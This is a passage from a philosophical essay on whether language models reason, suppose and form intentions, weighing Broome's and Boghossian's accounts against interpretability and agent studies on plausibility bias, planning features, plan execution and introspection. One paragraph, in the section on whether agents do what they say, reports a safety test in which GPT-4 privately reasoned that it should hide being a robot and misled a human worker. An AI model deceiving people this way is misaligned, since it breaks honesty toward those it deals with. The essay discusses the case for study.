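Models may have trouble with false premises because they confuse what follows from the premises with what is true. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for this confusion in the models' activations. They used 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises about categories and a conclusion. One example is "All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats." It is valid, but its conclusion is false, which they call implausible. They asked ten Qwen and Gemma models whether each syllogism was valid and, in a separate task, whether each conclusion was true.

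When Qwen2.5-32B had to answer immediately, its accuracy on the first task was:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the bias, or content effect, by averaging the two differences:

½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 points, which they write as 0.348.

The score runs from 0, if plausibility makes no difference to judgements of validity, to 1, if it entirely determines them. Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, scored 0.213.

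They then made two vectors by subtracting average activations, as Venhoff and colleagues did for kinds of reasoning step. The validity vector was the average activation just before the verdict "valid" minus the average just before "invalid", and the plausibility vector was the same difference for "true" and "false". The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.48 and 0.64, while the validity vector's similarities with vectors for two unrelated tasks were between −0.17 and 0.13. Models whose validity and plausibility vectors were more alike also tended to show more bias. The link was at least partly causal, because adding or subtracting the plausibility vector in some of the late layers often changed the verdict on validity, and doing the same with the validity vector often changed the verdict on plausibility.

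Finally, they tried to remove the bias. They subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to one layer while the model judged validity. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B hardly changed, from 81.6% to 82.2%.

Someone who supposes that pigs are birds and accepts that all birds have wings has to judge that "pigs have wings" follows, whatever she believes about pigs. If a model's judgement of whether something follows shares a direction with its judgement of whether it is true, the model will have trouble supposing, because it will tend to reject good inferences from premises it takes to be false. Proof by contradiction is an obvious case, since the reasoner is heading for a conclusion she rejects.

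However, the bias was much smaller when the models wrote out their reasoning first. It fell to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. The vectors for validity and plausibility were about as similar as before, so chain-of-thought reduces the bias without separating them. Bertolazzi and colleagues examined only the last token before the verdict and leave open how the written steps help. They suspect that the bias comes from the training data, in which most valid arguments also have true premises.

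Their vectors separate valid from invalid arguments and true from false statements. These distinctions don't identify suppositions, because a supposed sentence can be true or false and an argument from it can be valid or invalid. The other activation experiments described earlier didn't train a probe to tell supposed sentences from asserted ones either. An experimenter could do this with the puzzle about A and B. She could record the activations for "B is a knave" in line 2, where it rests on the supposition, and compare them with the activations for the same words in a puzzle that gives them as a fact. To check that the probe doesn't merely detect the word "suppose", she could also record the activations for those words after line 3, in a trace that wrongly repeats the claim as established.

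### How people compare

People show the same bias. Psychologists have known since at least the early 1980s that people often accept invalid syllogisms because the conclusions are plausible. Joishy and colleagues note that people can overcome the bias by deliberately setting aside what they believe, and this gave the researchers the idea of asking models about the facts first.

On the marble problems, people did much better than the models of 2024. According to Mondorf and Plank, every participant in the 2002 experiment reached the right answers, though not always for the right reasons. Supposing made up about 21% of the participants' strategies, compared with 55% for the model Zephyr-7B. Participants most often drew a diagram of the possibilities. People may prefer to avoid suppositions, but these participants had pencil and paper, and the models didn't.

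People and models also made some of the same mistakes. Both sometimes inferred from "if there is a blue marble, there is a white one" that "if there is no blue marble, there is no white one". Both tried to prove that there is either a pink marble or a black one, but not both, by showing only that a pink marble rules out a black one.

If Priya answered the puzzle about A and B by saying that both were knaves, we would conclude that she had forgotten that "B is a knave" depended on a supposition, not that she had never supposed anything. So a model's mistakes with suppositions are weak evidence that it doesn't suppose, especially when it usually handles suppositions correctly.

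## Whether stated plans are intentions

Most readers would take line 4 of the five-line trace, "I'll check with n = 6", as a plan. But "I'll" can also introduce a prediction. When Priya looks at the traffic and says "I'll be late", she doesn't intend to be late. A language model computes probabilities for its next token, so a sceptic could read every "I'll" in a trace as a prediction about text the model hasn't written yet.

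### The silent marker

English grammar doesn't settle whether a stated plan expresses an intention or a belief. Broome says the marker for intention is "often subtle or entirely silent". Some grammarians have claimed that "I will" marks an intention and "I shall" doesn't, but few people use the words that way. "I am going to attend the conference", "I shall attend" and "I will attend" can each express either one.

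A sentence about what someone will do usually makes an assertion, even when it expresses an intention. An exception is a notice at Broome's school that all gentlemen "will take changed exercise this afternoon", which was an order. But someone who says "I shall attend the conference" to express her intention also asserts that she will be there, so she expresses a belief as well.

Broome explains this with the principle that if you intend to do something, you normally believe that you will do it. He admits that the principle is controversial, but accepts it because it best explains how one sentence can express both an intention and a belief. If he is right, line 4 can be both a plan and a prediction, because a writer who plans the check normally also believes that it will happen. It remains open whether a model that writes line 4 has the intention as well as the belief.

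He says "normally" because of cases like this one. You always shop on Fridays. In July you learn that the shops will be closed on the last Friday in August, so you form an intention to shop the day before. By early August you have forgotten, and if somebody asked, you would say you were shopping on the Friday as usual. When the week comes, you will remember, write a list on Wednesday evening and go on Thursday. Your intention is a disposition that you had all along, although for a while you didn't believe you would do what you intended.

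A person can have an intention while nothing about it is in their mind. Asking a model what it is about to do is therefore an imperfect test of intention, since a wrong answer wouldn't prove that it had none.

### The conference example

Someone might say to herself:

1. I'll attend the conference.
2. Unless I register in advance, I won't attend it.
3. So I'll register in advance.

This is correct reasoning if all three sentences express beliefs, but premises are missing if the first and third express intentions. Under Broome's instrumental rule, she must also believe that registering is a means implied by attending, and that registering is up to her. Broome thinks the argument looks complete as practical reasoning only because the same sentences would be complete as reasoning about what will happen.

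Traces can contain the same ambiguity. Suppose a coding agent writes, "I'll submit the patch today. Unless I run the tests, I can't submit it. So I'll run the tests." If the submission script starts the tests automatically, the last sentence is a good prediction, and the agent has nothing further to do. If the agent has to start them, it needs to form a plan, even though the words are the same.

Reasoning about what will happen can't give anyone an intention. She intends to attend, so she normally believes that she will. She also believes the second sentence, so she seems able to conclude that she will register. But if she thinks that registering is up to her now, she won't believe that she will do it unless she believes that she intends to, and normally she won't believe that unless it is true. Broome concludes that the reasoning would be correct if she did it, but that her lack of an intention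 prevents her from doing it.

Kauppinen (2016), in *Practical Reasoning*, argues that the intention for an end works in the background of reasoning rather than as a premise. It motivates the reasoning and leads the person to treat facts about means as reasons. This fits the five-line trace quite well. No line states the aim of answering correctly, but checking a case only makes sense for someone who has that aim. If Kauppinen is right, it may be a mistake to look for a sentence that expresses a model's intention.

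### What intentions do

The American philosopher Michael Bratman explained intentions by what they do in planning. According to *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022), he held that they store the results of deliberation, commit a person to acting on them, and give her fixed points for further reasoning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that they pose problems about means, screen out other intentions, and lead people to track whether they are succeeding. Each of these roles suggests a test:

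| Role | Priya, who intends to go to Leeds | Test on line 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Settles a question | She stops wondering whether to go | The model goes on to the check without reopening whether to do it, unless something new comes up |
| Prompts reasoning about means | She looks up trains, then buses | The model works out 6², and tries another way if the first fails |
| Rules out conflicting plans | She turns down dinner in York that evening | If someone inserts "I'll answer with no further working", the model gives up one of the two plans |
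| Makes her track success | She notices that she is on the wrong train | If someone changes the 36 in line 5 to 64, the model notices that it hasn't checked 6 |

A plain prediction needn't do any of this. Priya predicts that she will be late, but she doesn't look for ways to be late as a result. Line 4 is a poor case for the second test, though, because squaring 6 takes hardly any planning.

Another test looks for the purpose behind an action. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), a user tells GPT-4 that he is having a heart attack, and GPT-4 tells him to call an ambulance. If it changes its advice when he adds that an ambulance is already on the way, then it intended him to call one. One could likewise tell a model that somebody has already checked n = 6. If its purpose was to catch mistakes, it should then try another number or stop. The definition behind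 this test comes from *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which warns that the definition assumes a system that uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and that it is unclear how far language models do this.

### How much a stated plan changes

*Thought Anchors* measured how much each sentence in a trace affects the final answer. The researchers took 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The traces covered ten problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second group they used only those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They defined a sentence's importance as the difference between the two groups' distributions of final answers.

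By this measure, sentences that state a plan or express doubt mattered more than those that recall facts or calculate. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits at four binary digits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where it proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary. It prepared a formula in the next six sentences, then computed the decimal value, 419,430, and had the correct answer, 19, by sentence 41.

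Sentence 13 seems to do what Bratman's first two roles require, since it settles how to proceed and the next sentences work out the means. A test that forces the model to answer immediately would not detect this, because the plan helps only later. But the measure shows only that the sentence influences what comes after it, and a prediction can do that too. The sample is small, and the researchers call the work preliminary.

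### Planning ahead inside the model

If line 4 expresses an intention, something in the model should probably be directed at the check before the model writes it out. The best-known evidence for such states comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Internal features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features and inserting others changed how the second line ended, but only if the researchers did this at the line break.

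Later studies suggest that not every model plans in this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in three families of models, and more easily in larger ones. Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information to produce the rhyme. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning. A representation of a future word must help cause both that word and an earlier word that prepares for it. For example, some models have a feature for "accountant" that makes them write "an" instead of "a" beforehand. When writing couplets, models often picked out a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

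Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, found that probes trained on a model's activations for a prompt could also predict how long the response would be, how many reasoning steps it would take and which option the model would choose. This is weak evidence of intention, because something can be predictable without being intended. For example, Priya's friends can tell from her mood that her next email will be long, though she hasn't decided to write a long one.

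*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of Bratman's account. The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct lists of two to four programming tasks to carry out in order, and identified 122 attention heads (units that move information between tokens) whose output carries the next task. They added that output to a separate run of the same model and asked it what operation was being performed. The answer matched what the model went on to write in about 60% of cases when the output came from the end of the previous line of code, and in over 90% when it came from the indentation, three tokens before the relevant code. Adding the output from the indentation to a run in another programming language made the model write the same operation there about 87% of the time on average.

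The model seems to reread the task list, compare it with the code so far, and work out what remains. It doesn't carry this state from token to token, which would be impossible over long stretches because each transfer uses up a layer. Changing what a wider set of 250 heads read in the list made the model switch to the other task about 94% of the time.

Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether the state they describe counts as a goal depends on the theory. It doesn't count if a goal must be a single state that lasts until the action is complete, but it does if a goal can be retrieved when needed, as some psychologists think people's goals are. Broome's shopper example supports the second view, since the shopper has an intention in early August that she isn't thinking about.

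The result is limited because the study took its tasks from the prompt and didn't test plans that the model writes for itself. Models of this size also didn't robustly keep to a goal when they met an obstacle. That is a serious gap, since much of what makes Priya's attitude to Leeds an intention is that she looks for a bus when the trains stop running.

### Whether agents do what they say

In a safety test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The worker it contacted jokingly asked whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason in private, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was, and then misled him. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) attributes something like an intention to the model only in a limited sense, because its plan depended entirely on a goal that people had given it. That seems too strict. If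 Priya registers for a conference only because her boss told her to go, she still intends to register.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and state a decision before acting. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated decision 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. When Wang instead used software to infer the decision from ordinary prose, Haiku's rate rose to 26%, mostly because the software mistook options the model had mentioned and rejected for its decision. Some reports of models ignoring their own reasoning may therefore be measurement errors. But the models stated their decisions just before acting, so the low rates are not surprising.

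Models carry out longer plans much less reliably. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had each of three models write a plan, then gave the plan back to that model to carry out. They counted a plan as kept if the agent took all the scorable steps in the stated order, even if it also took other actions. The proportion of plans kept ranged from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software problems to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on websites. It fell steeply as plans got longer. In a simulated household, Gemma kept about half of its plans with four or five steps and 4.8% of those with six or seven.

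Departing from a plan doesn't show that nobody intended it, since sensible people change their plans when they learn something. But Oota and colleagues have some evidence that the changes weren't always sensible. When software enforced the type of plan the model had chosen, success rose from 48% to 92% on household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software problems. The type of plan that did best on household tasks involves trying several candidates and picking the best, so part of that improvement may come from having more attempts.

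Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent under different instructions about how to proceed. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations of it and could improve success, as one would expect if models recover their goals by rereading. But reminders also help people.

If "I'll go left" expresses an intention, the model should have settled on going left by the time it writes this. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction. Its preference changed 6.0 times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the trace. In 753 decisions, they could identify where the model committed to a direction in writing.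 Its preference had settled earlier in all but one, by a median of 523 tokens.

A sentence like "I'll go left" therefore usually came after the choice, much as Broome's explicit reasoner puts into words an attitude she already has. But the earlier text still affected the choice, because when the researchers moved reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice matched the moved reasoning. In three cases they describe, the model chose a direction that led into a wall, though when asked separately it correctly reported that the direction was blocked. On Broome's principle, someone who intends to go left normally believes that she will. So either these cases aren't normal, or the model's output didn't express an intention.

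### Predictions that make themselves true

The general objection is that a system trained to predict text has no intentions. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) replies that language models, unlike autocomplete, have rich internal states that cause what they write, and that they probably do some implicit planning. The rhyme experiments have since given that reply some support.

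The objection also confuses the probability the model computes for the next token with whatever the sentence "I'll check with n = 6" predicts about later lines. During pretraining, the model's probabilities are predictions, because training scores them against existing text. When the software samples from them to write a new trace, there is no such text to match. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used then adjusts them according to the results they lead to. Kauppinen, following Broome, describes believing as taking a proposition to be true and intending as, among other things, an attitude of making it true. Reinforcement learning moves the probabilities some way towards intending, although a probability for one token is hardly an attitude to a proposition.

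A model's prediction of its next token can differ from the token it produces only because of random sampling. But a model can write "I'll check with n = 6" and never do the check, so its plan can differ from what it goes on to produce.

Intentions and beliefs about one's future actions are harder to separate when the model itself tries to tell them apart. Broome argues that nobody can reach an intention by reasoning about what she will do, because without the intention she can't conclude that she will do it. That may not hold for a model. If it writes "So I'll register" as a prediction, the words join the context and make it more likely to register. Its belief about the future would then help bring about the action, as an intention does.

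A self-fulfilling prediction isn't an intention. A nervous waiter may drop a tray because he keeps thinking he will, without intending to. A better waiter with the same thought would use both hands. To test how a model uses such predictions, one could add "I'll probably get a sign wrong here" to its algebra and count the sign errors. There should be more errors if the model merely continues the text in keeping with its predictions, and fewer if it uses the prediction as an agent would, to guard against the mistake.

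Side-effects offer a similar test. The *Primer* notes that agents needn't intend all the side-effects they expect. Suppose a coding agent writes, "I'll run the tests, which will take ten minutes", and they finish in two. It should carry on at once, because the ten minutes was only a prediction. If the tests fail to start, it should try to start them, because running them was its plan. An agent that reliably responds in these ways treats its plans differently from its predictions, even though it sampled both from the same kind of probabilities. None of the studies described here ran either test.

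The evidence on whether models have special knowledge of their own future behaviour is mostly negative. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Someone who has decided what to do can usually say so without studying agents in general. However, people don't plan to give in to pressure, so the result is little evidence about a plan stated in the middle of a trace.

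In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to separate text that a model meant to write from text that merely appeared in its answer. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the answer, and on the next turn the model disowned it as an accident. When he also added the activation pattern for "bread" to the model's activations on the text before the answer, the model accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so the difference in the model's response came from its earlier activations. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most strongly.

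Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, urge caution about Lindsey's related finding that models notice patterns added to their activations. They found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably say what, and then tended to guess common, concrete words. So a model that accepts "bread" might be responding to a general signal rather than to a record of what it meant to say.

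The same method would work on line 4. An experimenter could insert "I'll check with n = 6" where the model was about to write its answer. A person who found those words on her scrap paper in someone else's handwriting would have no reason to do the check. If the model does the check anyway, the sentence is working as an instruction, whoever wrote it.

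## Whether Broome's conditions are too strong

Even if a language model believes that n² is even and is only supposing that n is odd, line 3 of the trace, "But n² is even, so n is not odd", could still fail to be reasoning on Broome's account. He also requires the reasoner to be conscious of the contents she operates on and to follow a rule. Nobody knows whether any language model is conscious, and philosophers disagree about what it takes even for a person to follow a rule. If Broome's conditions are stronger than reasoning requires, a model could fail them and still be reasoning.

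### Being conscious of a step

Broome writes about active reasoning, the kind a person does. He contrasts it with a "jogging" account, in which she only calls some contents to mind and automatic processes then give her a new belief. Boghossian (2016), in *Rationality, reasoning and rules*, notes that Broome thinks it harmless to say that some reasoning works like this. A model without consciousness would therefore fail Broome's test for active reasoning but might still reason in the jogging way.

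Written chain-of-thought wouldn't fail Broome's conditions just because automatic processes produce each line. Broome (2012) points out in *Comments on Boghossian* that when you sign a letter, processes you don't control move your fingers in just the right way, and you are still the one who signs.

Boghossian explains why someone might want reasoning to be more than an automatic process. In an example he takes from Laurence BonJour, Norman is clairvoyant but doesn't know it. He becomes convinced that the US president is on a secret trip to Iran. The belief is true and comes from a reliable ability, but Norman can't find any reason for it, so keeping it would be irrational. Boghossian thinks the same about somebody who reliably believes q whenever she believes p and "if p, then q", but isn't aware that those two beliefs support the third.

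Line 3 looks better than Norman's belief because it states a ground for its conclusion. But Boppana and colleagues' results on easy questions suggest that the stated ground may not be the real one.

"Conscious" can also mean two things. A state may be conscious because it feels like something to be in it, or only because the person can report and use its content. Broome's phrase "as believed" doesn't settle which sense his account needs, though he denies that seeming right is a feeling.

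If consciousness is only availability, the contents of the trace easily count as conscious. Every line is in the context, later steps use it, and the model can repeat it when asked. It is harder to tell whether the attitudes count too. If someone stopped the model after line 1 and asked whether it was asserting that n is odd, it would probably answer that it was only supposing this, but anyone who had read the word "Suppose" could give the same answer. To show that the model's report draws on its own state, an experimenter would have to change the activations without changing the text, as Lindsey did with the word "bread". Nobody seems to have tried this with suppositions, and Lederman and Mahowald's caution about such results would apply to that experiment too.

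### Running the model a hundred times

A person's steady disposition, the answer she would usually reach, determines which of her answers are slips. Broome says that if no answer came up often, there would be no standard and so no rule.

The repetition is mostly hypothetical for a person, because she remembers her earlier attempts and gets tired. A language model can start again from exactly the same text. Suppose a hundred runs from "But n² is even, so n is" give "not odd" or "even" 94 times and "odd" six times. We would naturally call the six "odd" runs slips by the model's own standard. Developers already use something similar to improve answers. Højer mentions self-consistency, a 2023 method that samples several traces and keeps the most common answer.

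The comparison depends on how the software picks tokens, however. Take a yes-or-no question to which a model begins its answer with "Suppose" 40% of the time and with "Let" or "Since" 30% of the time each. After "Suppose" it answers no in 90% of runs, and after either of the other words it answers yes in 90%. Over many runs, the probability that it answers no is:

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

So yes is the usual answer, with probability 0.58. But at temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so it will begin with "Suppose" every time and may well answer no every time. That answer would be stable but would differ from the most common answer under ordinary sampling.

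It would be strange if changing the temperature changed which rule the model follows. Gottlieb and colleagues compare adjusting the temperature to attaching electrodes to someone's brain, which may change what she thinks but reveals nothing about how she got from one thought to another before. Their comparison suggests that the model's steady disposition, if it has one, lies in the probabilities it computes at some normal temperature, and that a run at temperature zero can depart from that disposition.

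A more important difference is that none of the hundred runs has access to the others. The experimenter compares them, whereas Broome's adder repeats her sum because she thinks she may have got it wrong. But Broome doesn't require her to check, as long as her answer would stop seeming right to her if she checked and got a different one. To test whether a model meets this condition, someone could insert a second calculation after line 3, in which n² comes out even when n is odd, and see whether the model withdraws its conclusion or looks for the mistake.

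Broome also says that a person who follows a rule must intend to follow that particular rule, though she needn't know where it will lead. He compares this to deciding to make a journey quickly or calmly, which is a choice between dispositions that would lead a traveller to respond differently to crowds. A user who writes "use proof by contradiction" seems to make this sort of choice for the model. Nobody made such a choice in the five-line trace, where the proof began as it did because the software sampled the word "Suppose". That is a poor reason to deny that the model was following a rule afterwards, since people often can't say why they tried one method first.

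### Whether a disposition can guide anyone

Boghossian thinks that no disposition, however steady, amounts to following a rule. He points out that a sugar cube that failed to dissolve in water wouldn't be making a mistake, so dispositions don't come with a standard of correctness. Modus ponens also applies to propositions of any length, but a person's dispositions are finite. Nothing in them seems to distinguish modus ponens from a variant that goes wrong only for propositions too long for her to handle. People are also disposed to make mistakes, and a rule read off their dispositions would include those mistakes. Finally, he argues that someone guided by a rule conforms to it because she accepts it. Accepting it can't just be a disposition to conform, because the disposition would then have to explain itself.

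Broome answers that the steady disposition supplies a standard and leaves room for mistakes. He grants that we may be unable to tell a correct rule from a bent one, but says this doesn't matter because someone who follows a bent rule is still reasoning. This helps the case that language models reason, since their logic may hold up in a five-line proof and fail in a much longer one. On guidance, he says the steady disposition is the state that encodes the rule and explains what the person does.

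Boghossian doesn't think that adding "it seems right to her" solves the problem. If the step seems right relative to modus ponens in particular, the reasoner must have some state that represents which rule she means, and the dispositions are no longer needed. If its seeming right is only her openness to correction, all his objections still apply. He would prefer a state that represents the rule and guides her without her having to reason from it. She can't always reason from it, because rule-following was supposed to explain reasoning. He says he has taken only "small steps" towards explaining how such a state would work.

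Markos Valaris raises a related worry in *What Reasoning Might Be*. A hypnotist could give you a disposition to believe that you hear trumpets whenever you believe that it is raining, and a separate disposition that makes this transition seem right to you. You still wouldn't be reasoning, because the feeling of approval would do nothing. Broome can reply that approval matters because it leaves you open to checking. But Valaris thinks that checking is itself reasoning. If you drop an answer after comparing it with a multiplication table, that is presumably because you reason that it can't be right if the table disagrees.

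Lines 4 and 5 of the trace could be what the hypnotist added. The check with n = 6 succeeds whatever lines 1 to 3 contain, so a model could have learned to approve of its proofs in this way separately from learning to write them. One could test this by replacing line 2 with bad algebra. If the approval then disappears, it responds to the proof, which is about as much as Broome asks. Boghossian would also require the guiding state, but it is hard to count its absence against a model while nobody can explain what that state is in a person.

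### Inference without endorsement

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set weaker conditions than Broome or Boghossian do. On their account, as Gottlieb and colleagues present it, a transition between two mental states is an inference if the states have sentence-like structure, a rule built into the mind's architecture applies to them because of that structure, and nothing else intervenes to cause the transition. They call this a bare inferential transition. The thinker needn't be conscious of it or take the premises to support the conclusion.

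A rule is "built in" if it would correctly describe all the relevant transitions without performance errors. A mind may make so many errors that the rule describes only a small part of what it does. So a hundred runs that mostly went wrong wouldn't show that the model lacked the rule, though by Broome's standard they would show that it was following a different one.

On the page, line 3 has the required structure:

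IF odd(n), THEN odd(n²)
NOT odd(n²)
So NOT odd(n)

We still have to show that the structure produces the step. Gottlieb and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 suggesting that transformers don't bind variables and are only partly systematic in how they combine parts. However, the experiments on people and countries that Chalmers describes suggest that models do bind variables, and models have since become much better at formal proofs. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that plausibility affects verdicts on validity, which is evidence against a purely formal rule because such a rule would not depend on plausibility. Scores on Mondorf and Plank's puzzles hardly changed when the puzzles used invented words, which is some evidence for such a rule. The account allows for any number of performance errors, so behaviour like this can't settle the question, and someone would have to find the rule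 inside the model.

### Forces on whole arguments

Hlobil holds that to infer is to attach a force to a whole argument, so marking the attitude taken to each line isn't enough. Take three sentences: "If n is odd, n² is odd. n² is even. n is not odd." Priya might believe each of them because a teacher told her so, without inferring anything. The marked contents would be the same as if she had made the inference. Adding "so" to the third sentence would indicate something about the three together. Broome would reply that a rule connects the marked contents. Hlobil agrees that something must connect them, but he doesn't think a step's seeming right can do so.

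His argument starts from the observation that it is irrational, and obviously so from your own point of view, to infer something while believing that your premises don't support it. An inference's seeming right to you doesn't commit you this strongly. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line still looks longer than the other after you learn that they are equal, and that isn't irrational. A step in a proof could likewise still seem right to someone who believed it was bad. So Broome's condition may be too weak on this point.

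We could test this on the trace by asking the model, straight after line 3, whether the earlier lines support that line. If the model answered no and went on relying on line 3, it would be in the state that Hlobil considers plainly irrational, and we might doubt that it had made an inference at all. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found something close to this, since models rejected steps from their own proofs when shown those steps in isolation. But the models did this in separate contexts, much as a student might write a bad step one day and reject it the next. The student would have changed her mind, which is rational.

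Hlobil's point about Hardy and Ramanujan, that nobody can acquire an inference by testimony alone, also applies to models trained on many textbooks. A model that has only learned that the words "so n is not odd" belong after certain lines has at best testimony that the conclusion follows from those lines.

### Reasoning without rules

Valaris gives an account of reasoning that doesn't use rules. He thinks that rules of reasoning are about beliefs and their contents, whereas a person who reasons is usually thinking about the world. On his view, to believe something is to rule out possibilities, and to infer a conclusion is to recognise that it holds in all the possibilities that your premises leave open. For example, Alma is playing poker and has the ace of hearts. When she first considers whether Beth has four aces, she sees at once that Beth can't have them, and in seeing this she comes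 to believe that Beth doesn't, without applying a rule.

On this view, "Suppose n is odd" in the trace is an instruction to consider only the possibilities in which n is odd. In line 2 the writer sees that n² is odd in all of them. Since the prompt rules out the cases where n² is odd, no case is left in which n is odd. She doesn't need a special mark for "n is odd" or a rule for discharging it, but she does need to remember which possibilities she is considering.

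Valaris's account also changes what we can infer from a model's mistakes. Psychologists have long known that people do better on a reasoning puzzle about a familiar topic than on an abstract puzzle with the same logical form. Valaris thinks this would be mysterious if reasoning consisted of applying formal rules, but natural if people have to consider possibilities, since familiar ones are easier to think about. So the effect of plausibility on models is evidence against a built-in formal rule, but much weaker evidence against the kind of reasoning Valaris describes.

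But on his account, understanding plays the role that rules play on Broome's. The reasoner has to know in which cases "n is odd" would be true, and to recognise those cases when she considers them. Anyone who shares Shanahan's doubts about whether a model knows where Burundi is will also doubt that it has this understanding. These doubts may be less serious in arithmetic, which doesn't require checking claims against the physical world.

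### The dispute over whether models think

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang published an argument in 2024 that language models don't think. As Gottlieb and colleagues report it, the argument has two premises: if language models think, they are rational; and if they think, they are not rational. Being rational here means making mostly correct inferences. The argument for the second premise is that if a model did think, the premises it reasons from would always be about patterns of words, which don't support conclusions about the world. In line 2, for example, the model would infer that n² is odd from the premise that "odd" often follows text like "4k²+4k+1, which is", but the frequency of a word is no evidence about n.

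Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise because bad inferences are still inferences, so a thinker could be thoroughly irrational. A maths teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Broome's account supports them here, since he counts fallacies as reasoning. The second premise would be a bigger problem for his account if it were true, because he requires the reasoner to operate on what sentences mean. But it assumes that a system trained on word patterns could only have beliefs about word patterns, and that assumption needs an argument.

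Their own view is that if language models think, they only associate. In people, hearing "Paris" may bring France to mind without any inference. If the trace worked like this, lines 1 and 2 would bring line 3 to mind, and it would be a coincidence of training that line 3 follows from them. On Broome's account this wouldn't be reasoning, for the same reason that Priya wasn't reasoning when the sunset reminded her of a building.

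Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish association from inference by asking what can change a transition. Someone who has been sick after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, will feel ill at its smell even after learning that the fish was poisoned and that lutefisk itself is harmless. Argument doesn't help, but extinction (repeatedly meeting one thing without the other) or counterconditioning (attaching an opposite value to it) does. The test classes a transition as associative if only these methods, and not reasons, can directly change it.

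They consider four ways of changing what a language model does. Further training on ordinary text is extinction, because a model that has only seen "sleep" followed by "furiously" will learn from Wikipedia to expect something else. Training on human ratings is counterconditioning, because low ratings discourage responses such as "that's a stupid question". Changing the temperature doesn't act directly on any particular transition. The fourth way, talking to the model, is the difficult case. If told that Baltimore isn't in Texas, a model will stop calling it the capital of Texas, which certainly looks like responding to a reason.

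Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a reason can move a thinker only if she believes it, that a model's beliefs would be stored in its weights (the numbers fixed in training), and that conversation leaves the weights unchanged. They conclude that the model can't have acquired the belief. Without this argument, the test would probably have the opposite result for the trace, because most current models would change line 3 if a user correctly objected after line 2 that the algebra was wrong.

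The step is doubtful. The attitudes that matter in a trace are temporary, and nobody would expect a model to store "n is odd", which is false by line 3, in its weights. People with severe amnesia can form few lasting memories, but they can still follow an argument and give up a conclusion while they keep its premises in mind. It would be strange to say that they are only associating, not reasoning, because they will forget the premises in an hour. Gottlieb and colleagues also conclude only that we may not be able to tell whether chatting changes a model rationally without first assuming that the model can infer. Fairly applied, their test seems to leave the question open.

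Højer objects to the word "reasoning" for a different reason. The definitions he collects mostly describe reasoning as thinking logically and systematically, whereas a language model is a fixed function from a context to probabilities for the next token, and nothing in its training guarantees that the function conforms to logic. He proposes measuring how closely it does. A model follows a rule to within δ if, whenever y follows from x by that rule, it gives y a probability of at least 1 − δ after x. If "odd" gets 0.96 after "But n² is even, so n is not", δ must be at least 0.04 for the rule behind line 3. Another measure compares the model's probabilities before and after a rewording that preserves the logic. If the probability of "odd" drops to 0.90 when "n² is even" is reworded as "n² is divisible by two", and the lost probability is spread across other words, the two distributions are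 0.06 apart.

Højer says that such figures would show only the stability of the function, which is very nearly Broome's steady disposition. Højer sees a regularity learned from data and concludes that "inference", in the statistical sense, is the better word. But Broome thinks that a person's rule-following is also a regularity in how she responds, together with the response's seeming right to her. A δ above zero is compatible with his account, since he requires neither perfect consistency nor good logic.

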